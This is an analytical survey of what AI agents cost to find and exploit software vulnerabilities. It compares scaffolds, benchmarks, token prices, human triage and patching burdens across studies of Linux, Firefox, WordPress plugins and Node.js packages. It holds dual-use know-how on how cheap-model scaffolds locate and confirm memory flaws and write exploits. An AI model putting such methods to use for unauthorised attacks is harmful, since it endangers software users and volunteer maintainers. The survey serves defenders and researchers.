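Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), at the University of California, Berkeley, found flaws at an even lower price. In *Revelio*, they searched seven programs written in C or C++ and found 19 previously unknown memory flaws for about $300, or $42 per project and $16 per flaw. Seven of the flaws have received CVE entries, so the cost per CVE was about $43.

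The projects were real software that Google's OSS-Fuzz service had been testing for five to eight years. OSS-Fuzz runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes, a method called fuzzing. Hou and colleagues picked the projects at random, so they had less opportunity than a vendor to choose a favourable target. Their search took about an hour per project.

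Revelio is cheap because it uses an inexpensive model for most of the reading. That model goes through every source file several times with a different focus each time. On one pass it looks at how the features in a file interact, and on another it looks for unchecked function inputs. Hou and colleagues would rather the model raise many false alarms at this stage than miss a real flaw, and the *Revelio* web page describes the stage as close to brute force.

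The system then discards suspected flaws unrelated to memory errors and merges duplicates. For each one that remains, it looks for an existing test program that can reach the suspicious code. It ranks the suspected flaws by whether a test program can reach them, how serious they seem and the model's confidence in them.

A stronger and more expensive model then takes the suspicions at the top of the list and tries to write an input that triggers each flaw. If the crash checker reports an error when the program runs on that input, Revelio counts a vulnerability. Otherwise, the suspicion is not sent to a maintainer.

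Hou and colleagues also compared Revelio with general coding agents on 100 projects from CyberGym, a benchmark of known vulnerabilities. Revelio used two of Anthropic's less expensive models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, and found 175 vulnerabilities. Among the general agents, Claude Code found 55 with the stronger Opus 4.7, Codex found 39 with GPT-5.5, and Sorcar found 31 with Opus 4.7. Token costs were similar, so each vulnerability the other agents found cost roughly three to six times as much.

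The scaffold can therefore affect the price as much as the model does. However, the test somewhat favored Revelio, because it rewarded finding memory errors that a crash checker can confirm. Revelio was built specifically for that task, while the coding agents are built for all kinds of programming.

Revelio's price also depends on work other people had already done. It needs a test program that can feed input to the suspicious code. Projects that have spent years in OSS-Fuzz have such programs ready, but somebody would first have to write them for a project that has none. Revelio also can't find flaws in code that no test program reaches, or flaws that don't involve memory errors, such as a missing password check.

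### Prices below a dollar

The lowest costs are for flaws in JavaScript and Java programs. *A Multi-Agent Framework for Automated Exploit Generation with Constraint-Guided Comprehension and Reflection* (2026) describes VulnSage, a team of agents that writes exploits for suspected flaws. The paper reports 146 zero-day vulnerabilities and an average cost of $0.97 per vulnerability.

The $0.97 is an average over all the cases that VulnSage worked on, whether or not it produced an exploit. In the terms used for other studies, it is a cost per run, so multiplying it by the 146 new flaws, which gives $142, doesn't give the cost of finding them. An exploit would still be cheap, at $1.94 if half of the runs succeeded or $9.70 if a tenth did.

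VulnSage also seems to begin with a report of a possible flaw, so the $0.97 may leave out the cost of finding the flaw. The most expensive case cost $3.49, more than three times the average, and the agents spent it trying to exploit a flaw that didn't exist. The report was wrong because the program already cleaned up the dangerous input before using it.

An average case took just under eight minutes and used 996,165 input tokens and 46,412 output tokens. The researchers used a Chinese Qwen model that cost 82 cents per million input tokens and $3.29 per million output tokens in October 2025. The average case therefore cost about 97 cents, with 82 cents for input and 15 cents for output. At GPT-6.2 Astra's list prices, the same tokens would cost $9.83 before any caching discount. The choice of model can thus change the price tenfold, although a stronger model might need fewer tokens or succeed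 more often.

*Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* (2026) reports an even lower cost, averaging 8.9 cents per package. Node.js runs JavaScript outside the browser, and its packages are pieces of code that programmers share. The study's agent, LLMVD.js, looks for places where outside input can reach a sensitive operation, such as opening a file, and then tries to confirm the flaw with an exploit.

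The researchers give two prices per exploit. The first, 8.4 cents, is the average amount spent per package the agent exploited, excluding packages where it failed. The second, 5 cents, is the total cost, including failures, divided by the number of valid exploits. It is lower only because the agent often wrote several exploits for the same package.

At 8.9 cents per package and 5 cents per exploit, the agent produced nearly 1.8 valid exploits for every package it examined. Packages picked at random from all published packages would surely not have that many flaws. Some exploits may also use the same underlying mistake in slightly different places. Five cents is a good estimate of the cost of exploiting a package that probably has a flaw, but searching ordinary packages would cost more per flaw because many of them would have none.

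### Why prices range from cents to thousands of dollars

The prices differ by a factor of tens of thousands, far more than the prices of the models do.

| Search | Target | What the cost is for | API cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMVD.js | Node.js packages | A valid exploit | $0.05 |
| VulnSage | JavaScript and Java programs | An attempt, successful or not | $0.97 |
| Revelio | Seven C and C++ projects | An error confirmed by a crash checker | $16 |
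| depthfirst | FFmpeg | A flaw with an input that reproduces it | $48 |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | Linux kernel | A distinct flaw with a root exploit and a draft patch | $1,280 |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Linux kernel | A distinct flaw with a root exploit | $3,094 |

Much of the difference comes from the target. The cost of a flaw depends on how much an agent spends on each line of code and how many lines it has to read before it finds something:

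cost per flaw = cost per line × lines per flaw

OpenAI spent about 43 cents for each of the 2.8 million lines of code that its scouts selected, and found one root flaw for every 2,950 lines. According to Daily Security Review, depthfirst's agent covered 1.5 million lines of FFmpeg for less than a tenth of a cent per line. It found one flaw for every 71,000 lines. OpenAI found about 24 times as many flaws per line but paid about 650 times as much per line, so each flaw cost it 27 times as much.

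Part of the 43 cents paid for exploits and patches. Most of the rest probably reflects the work of understanding and testing kernel code. An agent can test a video library by running it on a file, but to test a kernel flaw it has to start a virtual machine, which a failed attempt often crashes. Many kernel flaws also appear only when several parts of the system act in a particular order, so the agent has to understand code in more than one place.

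The type of flaw affects the cost less, at least when the target and the model stay the same. The best evidence is LLMVD.js, which looked for four types of flaw in the same kind of package. The most expensive type cost less than three times as much as the cheapest. Path traversal, in which an attacker can trick a program into opening files outside the folder it should use, was the cheapest at 5.1 cents per package. Prototype pollution, in which an attacker changes the template that JavaScript uses for all its objects, was the most expensive at 13.6 cents.

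The proof that researchers require affects the cost per finding much more. A candidate report needs no proof. Revelio needed an input that triggered a crash checker, which a computer can test in seconds. OpenAI's agents had to turn a flaw of that kind into full control of a protected machine, and they failed for almost half of the flaws they had reproduced. If every reproduced flaw had counted as a success, the cost per success would have been much lower, even before subtracting the money OpenAI spent on exploits.

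Automatic proof also removes the need to pay people to check findings, but many kinds of flaw have no automatic test. If a web application shows one customer another customer's invoice, for example, nothing crashes, so someone who knows what the application is meant to do has to decide whether that is a flaw.

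## The view that checking and fixing cost more than finding

Pesoli and colleagues argue that the scarce resource is now people's time to check and repair flaws. Agents can multiply the reports a software project receives, but they don't give it more maintainers or money. On this view, a price such as $16 or $48 per flaw is only the first part of the total cost.

### Five costs instead of one

Pesoli and colleagues divide the cost of a bug-hunting campaign into five parts:

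total cost = generation + validation + impact + remediation + maintainer triage

Generation is the cost of producing candidate reports, mostly tokens and machine time. Validation means reproducing each report and merging duplicates. Impact means showing what an attacker could do with a real flaw, which sometimes requires an exploit. Remediation means preparing a fix, with tests and an explanation, that someone else can review. Maintainer triage, in this model, covers everything the maintainers do, from deciding how urgent the flaw is to reviewing the patch and releasing it.

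The model estimates each of the last four costs by multiplying the number of items by the hours each one takes and an hourly wage. Validation covers every candidate report, while the other three costs apply only to reports that turn out to be genuine.

Pesoli and colleagues treat validation as part of producing a finding, since an unchecked report is only a suspicion. This gives

cost per validated finding = (generation + validation) / (candidate reports × share that are genuine)

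Suppose an agent uses $20 of tokens per report, and a checker who costs $100 an hour takes 45 minutes to review each one. The review costs $75, which brings the cost per report to $95. If every report is genuine, $95 is also the cost per validated finding.

If only one report in five is genuine, the firm has to buy and check five reports to get one finding. That costs $475, of which $100 is for tokens and $375 is for labour. The cost per finding is five times what it would be if every report were genuine, even though the model's price and the checker's speed are the same.

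This assumes that false reports take as long to check as genuine ones. If the checker could reject each false report in 15 minutes, the cost would fall to $275. But some false reports take much longer, because a maintainer may have to work through unfamiliar code and several versions of the program before concluding that an attacker can't reach the supposed flaw.

Repairs add a fixed amount to the cost of each genuine flaw, because developers don't patch false alarms. If preparing, reviewing and releasing a patch takes four hours, the total rises by $400, from $95 to $495 in the first case and from $475 to $875 in the second.

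Whether checking costs more than finding therefore depends on how much each report cost to produce. At $100 an hour, a $20 report costs as much as 12 minutes of a checker's time, so almost any careful check will cost more than the tokens. A candidate report in OpenAI's October search of Linux cost up to $526, which would pay for more than five hours of checking. LLMVD.js's cost of five cents per exploit would pay for less than two seconds, so including human labour would raise the lowest published costs by the largest proportion.

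### A campaign against WordPress plugins

In May 2026, researchers from the security companies TrendAI and CHT Security reported both a token cost and a checking time, which few others have done. They searched WordPress plugins, which add features such as online shops to websites built with WordPress.

Help Net Security's *$20 per zero-day is already the WordPress plugin reality* describes a system in which a model read a plugin's code and picked out likely flaws. The system then set up a test site, where an agent tried each attack through a browser. These tests removed more than 80% of the false positives before a person saw them. In 72 hours of scanning, the system found more than 300 vulnerabilities that the researchers rated critical, at an average token cost of about $20 each.

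The researchers then checked every finding by hand, spending 30 to 60 minutes on each. At that rate, one person would need 150 to 300 hours, or roughly four to eight weeks of full-time work, to check 300 findings that the agents had produced in three days. At $100 an hour, checking would cost $50 to $100 per vulnerability, two and a half to five times as much as the tokens. Steven Yu, one of the TrendAI researchers, called human review the main bottleneck.

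The figure of $20 in tokens per vulnerability may be too high. At that rate, the 300 vulnerabilities would have cost $6,000. The campaign's dashboard recorded about 222 million tokens, which implies a price of $27 per million. Agents mostly consume input tokens, and even input tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra cost only $8 per million. Either the dashboard missed part of the campaign or the tokens cost closer to $6 per vulnerability. If the lower figure is right, labour made up an even larger share of the total cost.

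Yu warns against expecting the same price outside WordPress plugins. Many of these plugins are written by one volunteer with no security budget, and code quality varies widely. In better code, an agent would have to read more to find each flaw, so the token cost would rise, but the time needed to check each finding might stay about the same.

### Contrast Security's $128,000

Contrast Security's *The Hidden Cost of AI Security Scanners* estimates a much larger gap between the cost of finding and the cost of checking. Contrast ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 over a business application with 1.8 million lines of code. The scan took seven hours, cost $315 and returned 3,560 findings. Contrast assumed that an engineer who costs $72 an hour would spend half an hour on each finding. Triage would then cost about $128,000, roughly 400 times the API cost.

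The $128,000 is a calculation, not a record of actual work. It includes all 3,560 findings, although Contrast says many are not worth triaging. Checking only the 1,000 that the scan rated high severity would cost $36,000.

Half an hour also seems too long for some of the findings. In one of Contrast's examples, the model flagged a database query as open to tampering, but the only value inserted into the query was a constant in the code. An engineer could probably dismiss that in a few minutes. At five minutes per finding, checking the whole list would cost about $21,400, still 68 times the API cost.

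Contrast deliberately kept the scan simple, so that it would resemble what a security analyst might build as a side project. The model had to judge the code without the full context of the running application. The WordPress researchers' system tested each suspected flaw first, so they would never have faced such a list.

Contrast says that the vast majority of the findings were noise but doesn't give the number of genuine ones. The cost per validated finding, including the checking, would be about $180 if 20% were genuine and about $3,600 if 1% were.

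With Contrast's second method, the model costs more than the people, the reverse of the first method. It used a team of agents that each specialised in one kind of flaw and traced how data moved through the program. The findings were better and needed much less triage. Contrast estimates that a full scan of the same application would cost $65,000 to $150,000 in total, including $43,000 to $107,000 in API fees, which is about two thirds of the total or slightly more.

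That estimate is also doubtful, because Contrast stopped the scan partway and extrapolated. On a 50,000-line application, the simple scan cost $3 and the team of agents cost $50. The simple scan cost about 105 times as much on the large application. If the team's cost had grown by the same factor, a full scan by the team would have cost about $5,250, far below Contrast's estimate. Contrast argues that costs rise faster than the amount of code, but it would have to explain why they rise so much faster for the team.

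Contrast Security sells software that monitors applications while they run and recommends such monitoring as the answer to noisy scans, so it benefits if AI scanning looks expensive, whether the money goes to engineers or to model providers. One of its product pages uses the same half hour per finding to estimate $6.4 million in triage costs for a company with 50 code repositories. Its $128,000 figure is best read as the cost of checking every finding from a noisy scan.

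Tokens can also cost more than people when an organisation scans its code constantly. Tenable's *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* estimates that continuous scanning with the model could cost $500,000 a year per full-time employee, more than three times the $150,000 a year that Contrast allows for a security engineer. Tenable sells its own security scanners, so it too has an interest in the comparison.

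### When most of the reports are good

Better agents would solve the problem of false reports, but Mozilla's experience with Firefox suggests that other problems would remain.

Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 bugs that Claude Mythos Preview had found. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), 180 were high severity, 80 were moderate and 11 were low. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs from all sources in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. More than 100 people contributed code, while others triaged bugs, tested the fixes and managed the releases. Mozilla describes long working days over several months.

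Mozilla had already made the earlier stages cheap. Its agents wrote and ran a test case for each suspected flaw and dropped those they couldn't reproduce. It also avoided most of the cost of showing impact, because it generally doesn't write exploits to judge a bug's severity. Instead, it rates certain kinds of memory error as high severity on the assumption that a determined attacker might exploit them. Even so, fixing the bugs occupied much of the organisation.

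Mozilla doesn't give the hours worked or the API cost, so we can't calculate whether the labor cost more than the API use. The hundred contributors may not have worked on the bugs full time. But if each of the 271 bugs took one eight-hour day to triage, repair, review and test, at $100 an hour the work would cost about $217,000, or $800 per bug. That $800 would be many times the $16 or $48 per flaw in the cheap searches, but less than the $1,280 that OpenAI paid per Linux flaw.

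The same thing has happened on a smaller scale at curl, an open-source tool for transferring data. The project closed its bug bounty on 1 February 2026, after receiving many worthless AI-written reports. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, says that worthless reports are no longer a problem, but that reports now arrive at about double the 2025 rate. In a later post quoted by Willison (2026), Stenberg says that the project receives more than one report a day, most of them long and detailed, and that he is working more than ever.

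In the cost model, each validated finding costs less when a larger share of reports is genuine. But the maintainer's work can increase even if the number of reports stays the same, because a genuine report leads to a patch, a review and a release, while a false one is only rejected.

Anthropic (2026) says that human review limits how many flaws it can report. By 2 November 2026, its models had produced 37,966 candidate reports on open-source software. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009 (94.2%). Maintainers had received 5,087 reports, including 3,225 that Anthropic sent without an independent review, and had patched 629 of the flaws.

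The backlog has also grown. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of 23,019 candidates by 22 May, leaving 21,119 unreviewed. By November, the firms had reviewed more than three times as many, but 31,590 were still unreviewed.

The 629 patches cover only 12% of the reported flaws, but that share will rise because some of the reports were recent and maintainers need time to respond. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says high- and critical-severity bugs took an average of two weeks to patch. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

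### How far reviewers agreed with the model

If the model's severity ratings were reliable, people could skip some of the checking and start fixing the worst flaws. Anthropic hired professional security contractors to check reports before sending them to maintainers. Carlini and colleagues say that in 198 such reviews, the contractors' severity rating matched the model's 89% of the time and was within one level of it 98% of the time.

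Carlini and colleagues used this result to estimate that the model had found thousands of severe flaws. Tom's Hardware objected that they were extrapolating from 198 reviews. Later figures from a larger sample were less favourable. By May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. They confirmed 1,587 as genuine, but rated only 1,094 of those (69%) high or critical.

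The software company Echo found even less agreement on 27 of the flaws that had received CVE entries. According to Help Net Security, the model's severity rating differed from the later independent one in 14 cases and was too high in 13 of them. For example, the model rated a flaw in Temporal Server as critical, but the maintainers rated it low because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential to use it.

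Neither the 198 reviews nor Echo's 27 flaws are a random sample of everything the model found. Reviewers confirmed a high share of the reports as genuine, but Echo points out that those reports weren't a random sample, since Anthropic probably sent its most promising candidates first. The remaining 31,590 may contain more false alarms. As long as the model overrates some flaws, a team that follows its ratings will spend time on minor problems while serious ones wait.

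### Checks that need no person

People who think exploits are cheap can reply that much of this checking doesn't need a person. Carlini and colleagues say that a crash checker such as AddressSanitizer, the kind of test Revelio relied on, perfectly separates real memory errors from false reports. When they sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs that Claude Opus 4.6 had found, Mozilla confirmed all of them. For memory errors, a few seconds of machine time can replace most of the 45 minutes of checking in the example, which lowers the cost per validated finding from $95 towards $20.

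Pesoli and colleagues, however, count only 22 of the same 112 reports (19.6%) as genuine vulnerabilities. Both counts are correct. Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team* explains that 22 of the bugs affected security and 90 were other bugs. Some of the less serious ones were assertion failures, in which a program detects an error and stops itself. A crash checker can confirm that a program misbehaves, but someone still has to decide whether the bug affects security.

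The 19.6% is also weak evidence of how well the agent could have sorted the bugs. Anthropic checked each bug itself at first. But Mozilla encouraged it to send everything in bulk, even when Anthropic wasn't sure a crash affected security, so Mozilla was evidently willing to do the sorting.

Pesoli and colleagues estimate the cost of checking the 112 reports. They assume each report takes half an hour to two hours to check, at $100 to $250 an hour, for a total of $5,600 to $56,000, or $255 to $2,545 for each of the 22 vulnerabilities. Anthropic did not publish the API cost of the search, so Pesoli and colleagues assume it was $5,000 to $20,000, or $227 to $909 per vulnerability. On these assumptions, checking costs between about a quarter as much as finding and eleven times as much.

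They present this as a rough test, not a measurement. The low end seems more realistic for Firefox. Mozilla says each report came with a small test case that let its engineers reproduce the bug quickly, and that they began adding fixes to the browser within hours. Given that, two hours of checking per report seems unlikely.

A working exploit also proves that a flaw can be exploited, and Carlini and colleagues found that it can correct a human misjudgement. They might have concluded from reading the code that a standard protection would block attacks on one flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, but the model's exploit showed that the protection didn't apply there.

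But proving a flaw by writing an exploit costs money. The two Firefox exploits that Opus 4.6 wrote cost Anthropic about $4,000, including failed attempts, and worked only with some of the browser's protections removed. A failed attempt doesn't prove that a flaw can't be exploited, since a better attacker might succeed. An exploit also can't show that a patch is safe to release. Anthropic checks that its patches remove the flaw and that the program still works, but it advises maintainers to review them as carefully as code from any other outside contributor.

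A logic flaw lets a program do something its designers never intended, such as log a user in without a password. The program doesn't crash, so a crash checker has nothing to detect. Carlini and colleagues say they lose their near-perfect check on such findings. They also say Mythos Preview can reliably identify what a program is supposed to do, which would help it find these flaws, but the model would still be checking its own findings.

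These flaws can be among the most valuable findings. The two clearest genuine flaws in Contrast's test of three scanners were of this kind, and both gave users access they should not have had. Yu says a person sometimes has to decide whether a feature is intended or malicious. His agents also got stuck when an attack needed a valid user account, a working payment key or a code sent by text message.

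Contrast tested whether models could do the judging instead. Claude reviewed 523 findings it had produced, confirmed only 1.1% and marked 73% as needing more analysis. A panel of Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did better, confirming 14.9% and leaving 57% for further analysis. Engineers who reviewed the results judged half of the remaining findings to be false. Newer models might do better.

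Wordfence's *A New Threat Landscape Meets A New Kind of Defender* (2026) describes a system that may have gone further. Wordfence, which sells security software for WordPress, says its AI system produced 88 published vulnerability reports in 30 days on its own. WordPress plugins rarely have the memory errors that a crash checker detects, so the system must have had another way to test its findings. We can't tell from this count how many false reports the system made, or how long plugin developers needed to fix the real vulnerabilities.

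### What an attacker doesn't have to pay for

Even if all the checking were automatic, maintainers would still have to repair the flaws. An attacker needs only one working exploit and has no reason to write a report, prepare a patch or wait for a release. Attackers therefore avoid two of the model's five costs, remediation and maintainer triage. They also spend less on validation, because an agent can test whether a flaw is genuine by trying to exploit it.

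Suppose an agent writes 20 reports at $20 each. Four describe real flaws, and an agent can exploit one of the four. If the attacker spends another $10 per report on exploit attempts, the one working exploit costs $600. The 16 false reports cost only the tokens spent on them because nobody reads them.

A defender with the same 20 reports pays $400 for tokens and $1,500 for someone to check the reports at 45 minutes each. If the four repairs take eight hours each at $100 an hour, they add $3,200, for a total of $5,100. A perfect crash checker would save the $1,500 but none of the $3,200. For the extra money, the defender removes four flaws for everyone who installs the update, including any that a more skilled attacker could have exploited.

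The attacker's $600 also leaves out some of the cost of an attack. Mozilla points out that one serious bug is usually not enough to take over Firefox, because the browser keeps web pages in restricted processes. A real attacker generally has to combine several exploits.

Attackers can also get in without exploits. Pesoli and colleagues cite Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches, in which attackers first got in by exploiting a vulnerability in 20% of cases, by abusing login credentials in 22% and by phishing in 16%. If stolen passwords are cheaper, a lower price per exploit may make little difference to an attacker. Exploits become more attractive where they are now the cheapest way in. Yu thinks this has already happened with WordPress plugins, where anyone with a motive and a credit card could run a similar search.

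The right figure depends on whose cost we want to know. The API cost, including failed attempts, is a reasonable starting point for an attacker with a private copy of the target. A company securing its own software has to add the wages of the people who check the findings and fix the software.

Someone who spends $20 on a vulnerability report about open-source software and submits it unchecked has often left most of the work to a volunteer. Pesoli and colleagues want companies that rely on open-source software to pay for the checking and prepare a patch before they contact the maintainers. The researchers would judge such work by accepted repairs per hour of the maintainers' time.

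Repairs can be much faster when the code's owners make them. Anthropic reports that companies used its Claude Security scanner to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the first three weeks after its release. Over several months, open-source maintainers had patched only 97 of the flaws that Anthropic's models found. Anthropic attributes much of the gap to companies repairing their own code, while most open-source repairs depend on volunteers and a slower process of private disclosure.

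## The view that published figures cannot be compared

Some researchers and practitioners object to ranking these prices at all. Each price comes from a particular combination of model, scaffold, target, hints and success test, and two studies rarely share more than one or two of these. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) conclude that a model's name is not enough to identify a result.

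The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) lists cost per success among the standard metrics for security agents. But only 32% of the studies covered by *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* report cost or token use in any form.

### Ten tasks, four agents

The best evidence for this view comes from Lu and Chen, who ran four agents on the same ten tasks. Codex with GPT-5.5 cost $2.68 per success. The other three, OpenCode, EnIGMA and the Cybench agent, all used DeepSeek-V4-Pro. OpenCode is a general coding agent, while EnIGMA and the Cybench agent come from academic work on hacking competitions. Because these three used the same model, differences between them come from the scaffold or from luck.

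OpenCode solved all ten tasks for $8.58, or $0.86 per success. EnIGMA solved five for $21.06, or $4.21 each, and the Cybench agent solved five for $49.34, or $9.87 each. These totals include the failed runs. Under the stricter test, in which the input must not crash the repaired program, the cost per success rises to $1.07 for OpenCode and $16.45 for the Cybench agent.

Lu and Chen then gave each agent four cost-saving methods, one at a time. Together with the runs that used no method, that makes twenty groups of ten runs. AgentDiet compresses the history that the agent resends at each step. Revelio suggests likely flaws in a file, PAgent reports which code a test input reached, and CodeGraph maps which functions call which. Dividing each total by the number of tasks solved gives these costs per success:

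| Agent | No method | AgentDiet | Revelio | PAgent | CodeGraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | $0.86 | $1.13 | $1.01 | $1.10 | $1.12 |
| Codex (GPT-5.5) | $2.68 | $1.99 | $2.48 | $1.70 | $2.23 |
| EnIGMA | $4.21 | $6.31 | $4.20 | $7.74 | $29.11 |
| Cybench agent | $9.87 | $7.03 | $13.03 | $2.54 | $10.65 |

With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the highest cost is 34 times the lowest, although only the software around the model changed.

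Lu and Chen think how the agents handle their history explains part of the gap. EnIGMA and the Cybench agent cut off old material, so they may have to read the same code again. EnIGMA used 60.3% of its tokens on locating and understanding code, compared with 39.7% for OpenCode. This is consistent with the explanation, but the experiment didn't isolate the effect of history handling.

The two academic agents also often finished a run without trying any input on the program. This happened in 17 of EnIGMA's 50 runs and in 17 of the Cybench agent's runs, and all 34 failed. OpenCode tried an input in every run.

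Locating and understanding code used the most tokens across all 200 runs but accounted for 28.4% of the obstacles in failed runs. Working out the flaw and how to trigger it used less than half as many tokens but accounted for 40.3% of the obstacles, the largest share. A method that makes reading code cheaper can therefore save money without solving more tasks.

### Why the cost-saving methods gave mixed results

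Lu and Chen compared each of the 160 runs that used a method with the same agent's run without it. Both runs succeeded and the method lowered the cost in only 39 pairs (24.4%).

OpenCode already solved every task, so a method could help only by lowering its cost, but all four methods raised it by 18% to 31%. The most common problem across the agents was that a method supplied the wrong information. Revelio's suggestions sometimes concerned a different flaw or left out a condition that the input had to meet.

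The methods can also cost more than they save. Revelio cut Codex's model bill by 39%, but Revelio's own model calls raised the total to 15% above the original. A study that published only Codex's bill would have reported a 39% saving.

The Cybench agent's bill was $49.34 without PAgent and $15.25 with it, and the agent had one more success with PAgent. But in seven of the ten runs, according to Lu and Chen, the agent couldn't get PAgent's output, didn't use it or had no occasion to. Each combination also ran only once per task, so much of the saving may be luck.

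A later test supports this suspicion. Lu and Chen picked 20 other tasks at random from the same benchmark and ran Codex on them with the same model. Every method's effect on Codex's bill reversed. AgentDiet, PAgent and CodeGraph had cut the bill by between 21% and 27% on the first ten tasks, but raised it by between 26% and 41% on the new ones. Revelio had raised it by 15%, and now cut it by 2%.

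Codex without any method solved 17 of the 20 tasks for $132.65, or $7.80 per success. That is nearly three times the earlier figure of $2.68, although only the sample of tasks differed and the agent, model, benchmark and success test were the same.

Lu and Chen used these 20 tasks to test their own tool, AVRI, which saves what the agent has learned about how input reaches a suspicious piece of code. It cut Codex's cost by 18% and OpenCode's by 24% without losing any successes. The other methods' results changed so much between the two sets of tasks that one run per task is weak evidence that the saving would hold up in further tests.

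### Attack and defence under a spending limit

Kassianik and colleagues tested different models with the same scaffold. To measure attack ability, they used Cybench, a benchmark of 39 hacking-competition challenges in which the agent has to recover a hidden piece of text called a flag. Every model tried each challenge three times, usually with a limit of $2.10 per attempt, and attempts that went over the limit counted as failures.

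For defence, the models used BOTS v1, a public set of security logs from the software company Splunk, to answer 31 questions about two attacks on a fictional company. The questions are worth 10,300 points in total. The defence bill includes paid lookups, such as records of who owned a web address. Neither bill includes servers, storage or analysts' time.

| Model | Challenges solved | Cost per solve | Defence score | Cost per 1,000 points |
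|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.1% | $1.16 | 81.0% | $6.76 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 86.4% | $1.45 | 73.0% | $5.79 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.2% | $3.18 | 93.9% | $2.98 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.4% | $0.42 | 91.4% | $4.70 |

Opus 4.8 was the most expensive of these four models at attack and the cheapest at defence, so a cost ranking from one kind of task doesn't hold for the other.

GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest cost per solve because it refused 106 of 117 attempts, and a refusal uses very few tokens. A buyer who chose a model by cost per solve alone would therefore have picked one that refused most attempts. After OpenAI verified the researchers' account in July 2026, Sol solved 87.2% of the challenges, though verification may not explain the whole rise because other things may also have changed in the meantime.

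The spending limit also affects the cost per solved challenge. Kassianik and colleagues replayed DeepSeek v4 Flash's attempts as if the limit had been 80 cents, and found that it would have solved 76.1% of the challenges at $1.03 each. With the higher limit, it solved about four more for another $18.45, or roughly $4.60 each, because the remaining challenges were harder. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026), which also includes Cybench, sets its limit at $3 per attempt. At defence, doubling DeepSeek's limit to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%.

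Published figures also differ in how they divide cost by successes. The $1.16 for GPT-5.5 is its $42.47 bill divided by 36.7, the average number of challenges it solved in one round of 39. But the bill appears to cover all three rounds, because Opus 4.8's bill of $94.58 is more than one round could cost under the limit ($81.90). The usual method, dividing the bill by all 110 successful attempts, gives 39 cents for GPT-5.5. Comparing the $1.16 with figures calculated that way would make GPT-5.5 look three times as expensive as it is.

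GPT-5.5 had also probably seen some of the answers to the defence questions in training, because BOTS v1 is old and public. The model got 54.9% of the points from the questions alone, without logs or tools. Part of its cost per point is therefore probably the cost of recalling answers. Include Security's *Web App Pentesting in the AI Era* (2026) describes a test that avoids this problem. The company tested agents on a web application that it uses to assess job applicants. It knows the application's flaws and has never published the source code.

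Despite these problems, Kassianik and colleagues want benchmarks to report cost beside the success rate, at fixed spending limits, because a security team has a limited budget. The team can't work out what it can afford from a success rate achieved with unlimited tokens.

### Cheap models and expensive models

A test on phpIPAM, a web application for managing network addresses, shows that a cheap model can do better than an expensive set-up. PentesterLab (2026) reports that Eddie Zhang tried several AI tools on a flaw that had no public description at the time. Strix, an autonomous hacking agent, missed it after almost 12 hours and 60 million tokens. Leading commercial models found it on only some attempts. A model running on local hardware found it every time with a much simpler scaffold.

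The simple scaffold made the model read the program one file at a time, and almost every model noticed the flaw when it reached the right file. The review used 120 million tokens, twice as many as Strix. At Heelan's price of $1 per million tokens for Opus 4.5, the successful review would have cost $120 and the failed Strix run $60. The review was affordable because it ran on a local model, which costs little beyond electricity once someone has bought the hardware.

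One missed flaw in one run is weak evidence about Strix in general. The flaw was also minor. CVE Program's *PHPIPAM Authenticated LFI* (2026) rates its severity 2.3 out of 10, and it affects a feature that is off by default. But the same simple scaffold later found a previously unknown and since patched flaw in another program, myVesta, within eight hours.

Someone who tested only Strix could reach the opposite conclusion about cheap models. *Agentic AI pentesting with Strix* (theartificialq, 2026) ran 18 models in Strix and found that serious testing needed large, expensive ones. Both results could be right, because an autonomous agent has to choose where to look, which probably takes a better model than reading every file in order.

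The security company Forescout compared commercial and open models on a wider range of work. It gave eight models from 2026 the same simple prompts, meant to imitate an inexperienced attacker. All eight found the flaws in two short code samples. Four wrote a working exploit for an easy practice program, and only Claude Opus 4.6 and the open model Kimi K2.5 also exploited a harder one. GPT-5.3-Codex refused both exploit tasks.

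Forescout then asked the models to find serious flaws in an old version of OpenNDS, software that runs the login pages of public Wi-Fi networks. Each model had five runs. Opus 4.6 succeeded in three, one of which found a new flaw that Forescout's researchers had missed. Gemini 3 Pro and the open model DeepSeek 3.2 succeeded once each, and the other five models, including Kimi, never did. Kimi had matched Opus at writing exploits but reported false alarms in all five searches, which is a reason not to judge a model by one kind of task.

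Forescout spent less than $0.70 on DeepSeek 3.2 for all its tasks. People quote numbers like this, so it is a good test of what a published figure needs to include.

### What a comparable figure has to state

The experiments above make clear that the necessary details include the scaffold, the target, the success test and the spending limit. Several others can change a price just as much.

Token prices affect the cost of a search even when the amount of work is fixed. APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) describes a search that uses about 10 million tokens and costs $150 on Claude Opus or $30 on the smaller Claude Sonnet. The Opus price works out to $15 per million tokens, fifteen times what Heelan paid for Opus 4.5. Differences in model version and caching could explain the gap, so a study needs to include the exact model version, the date and the token rates.

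Publishing token counts instead of dollar costs wouldn't make the figures comparable. In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026), ten models attempted the same ten challenges in the same test system, and average use ranged from 8.8 million to 58.1 million tokens per run. The best-scoring model used fewer tokens than several weaker models.

Even limiting the code a model receives can be a hint. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* reports a test on a known flaw in OpenBSD. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro missed the flaw in all eight attempts when given the whole file. Models did much better when they received only the function that contained it. In a real search, finding that function is much of the work.

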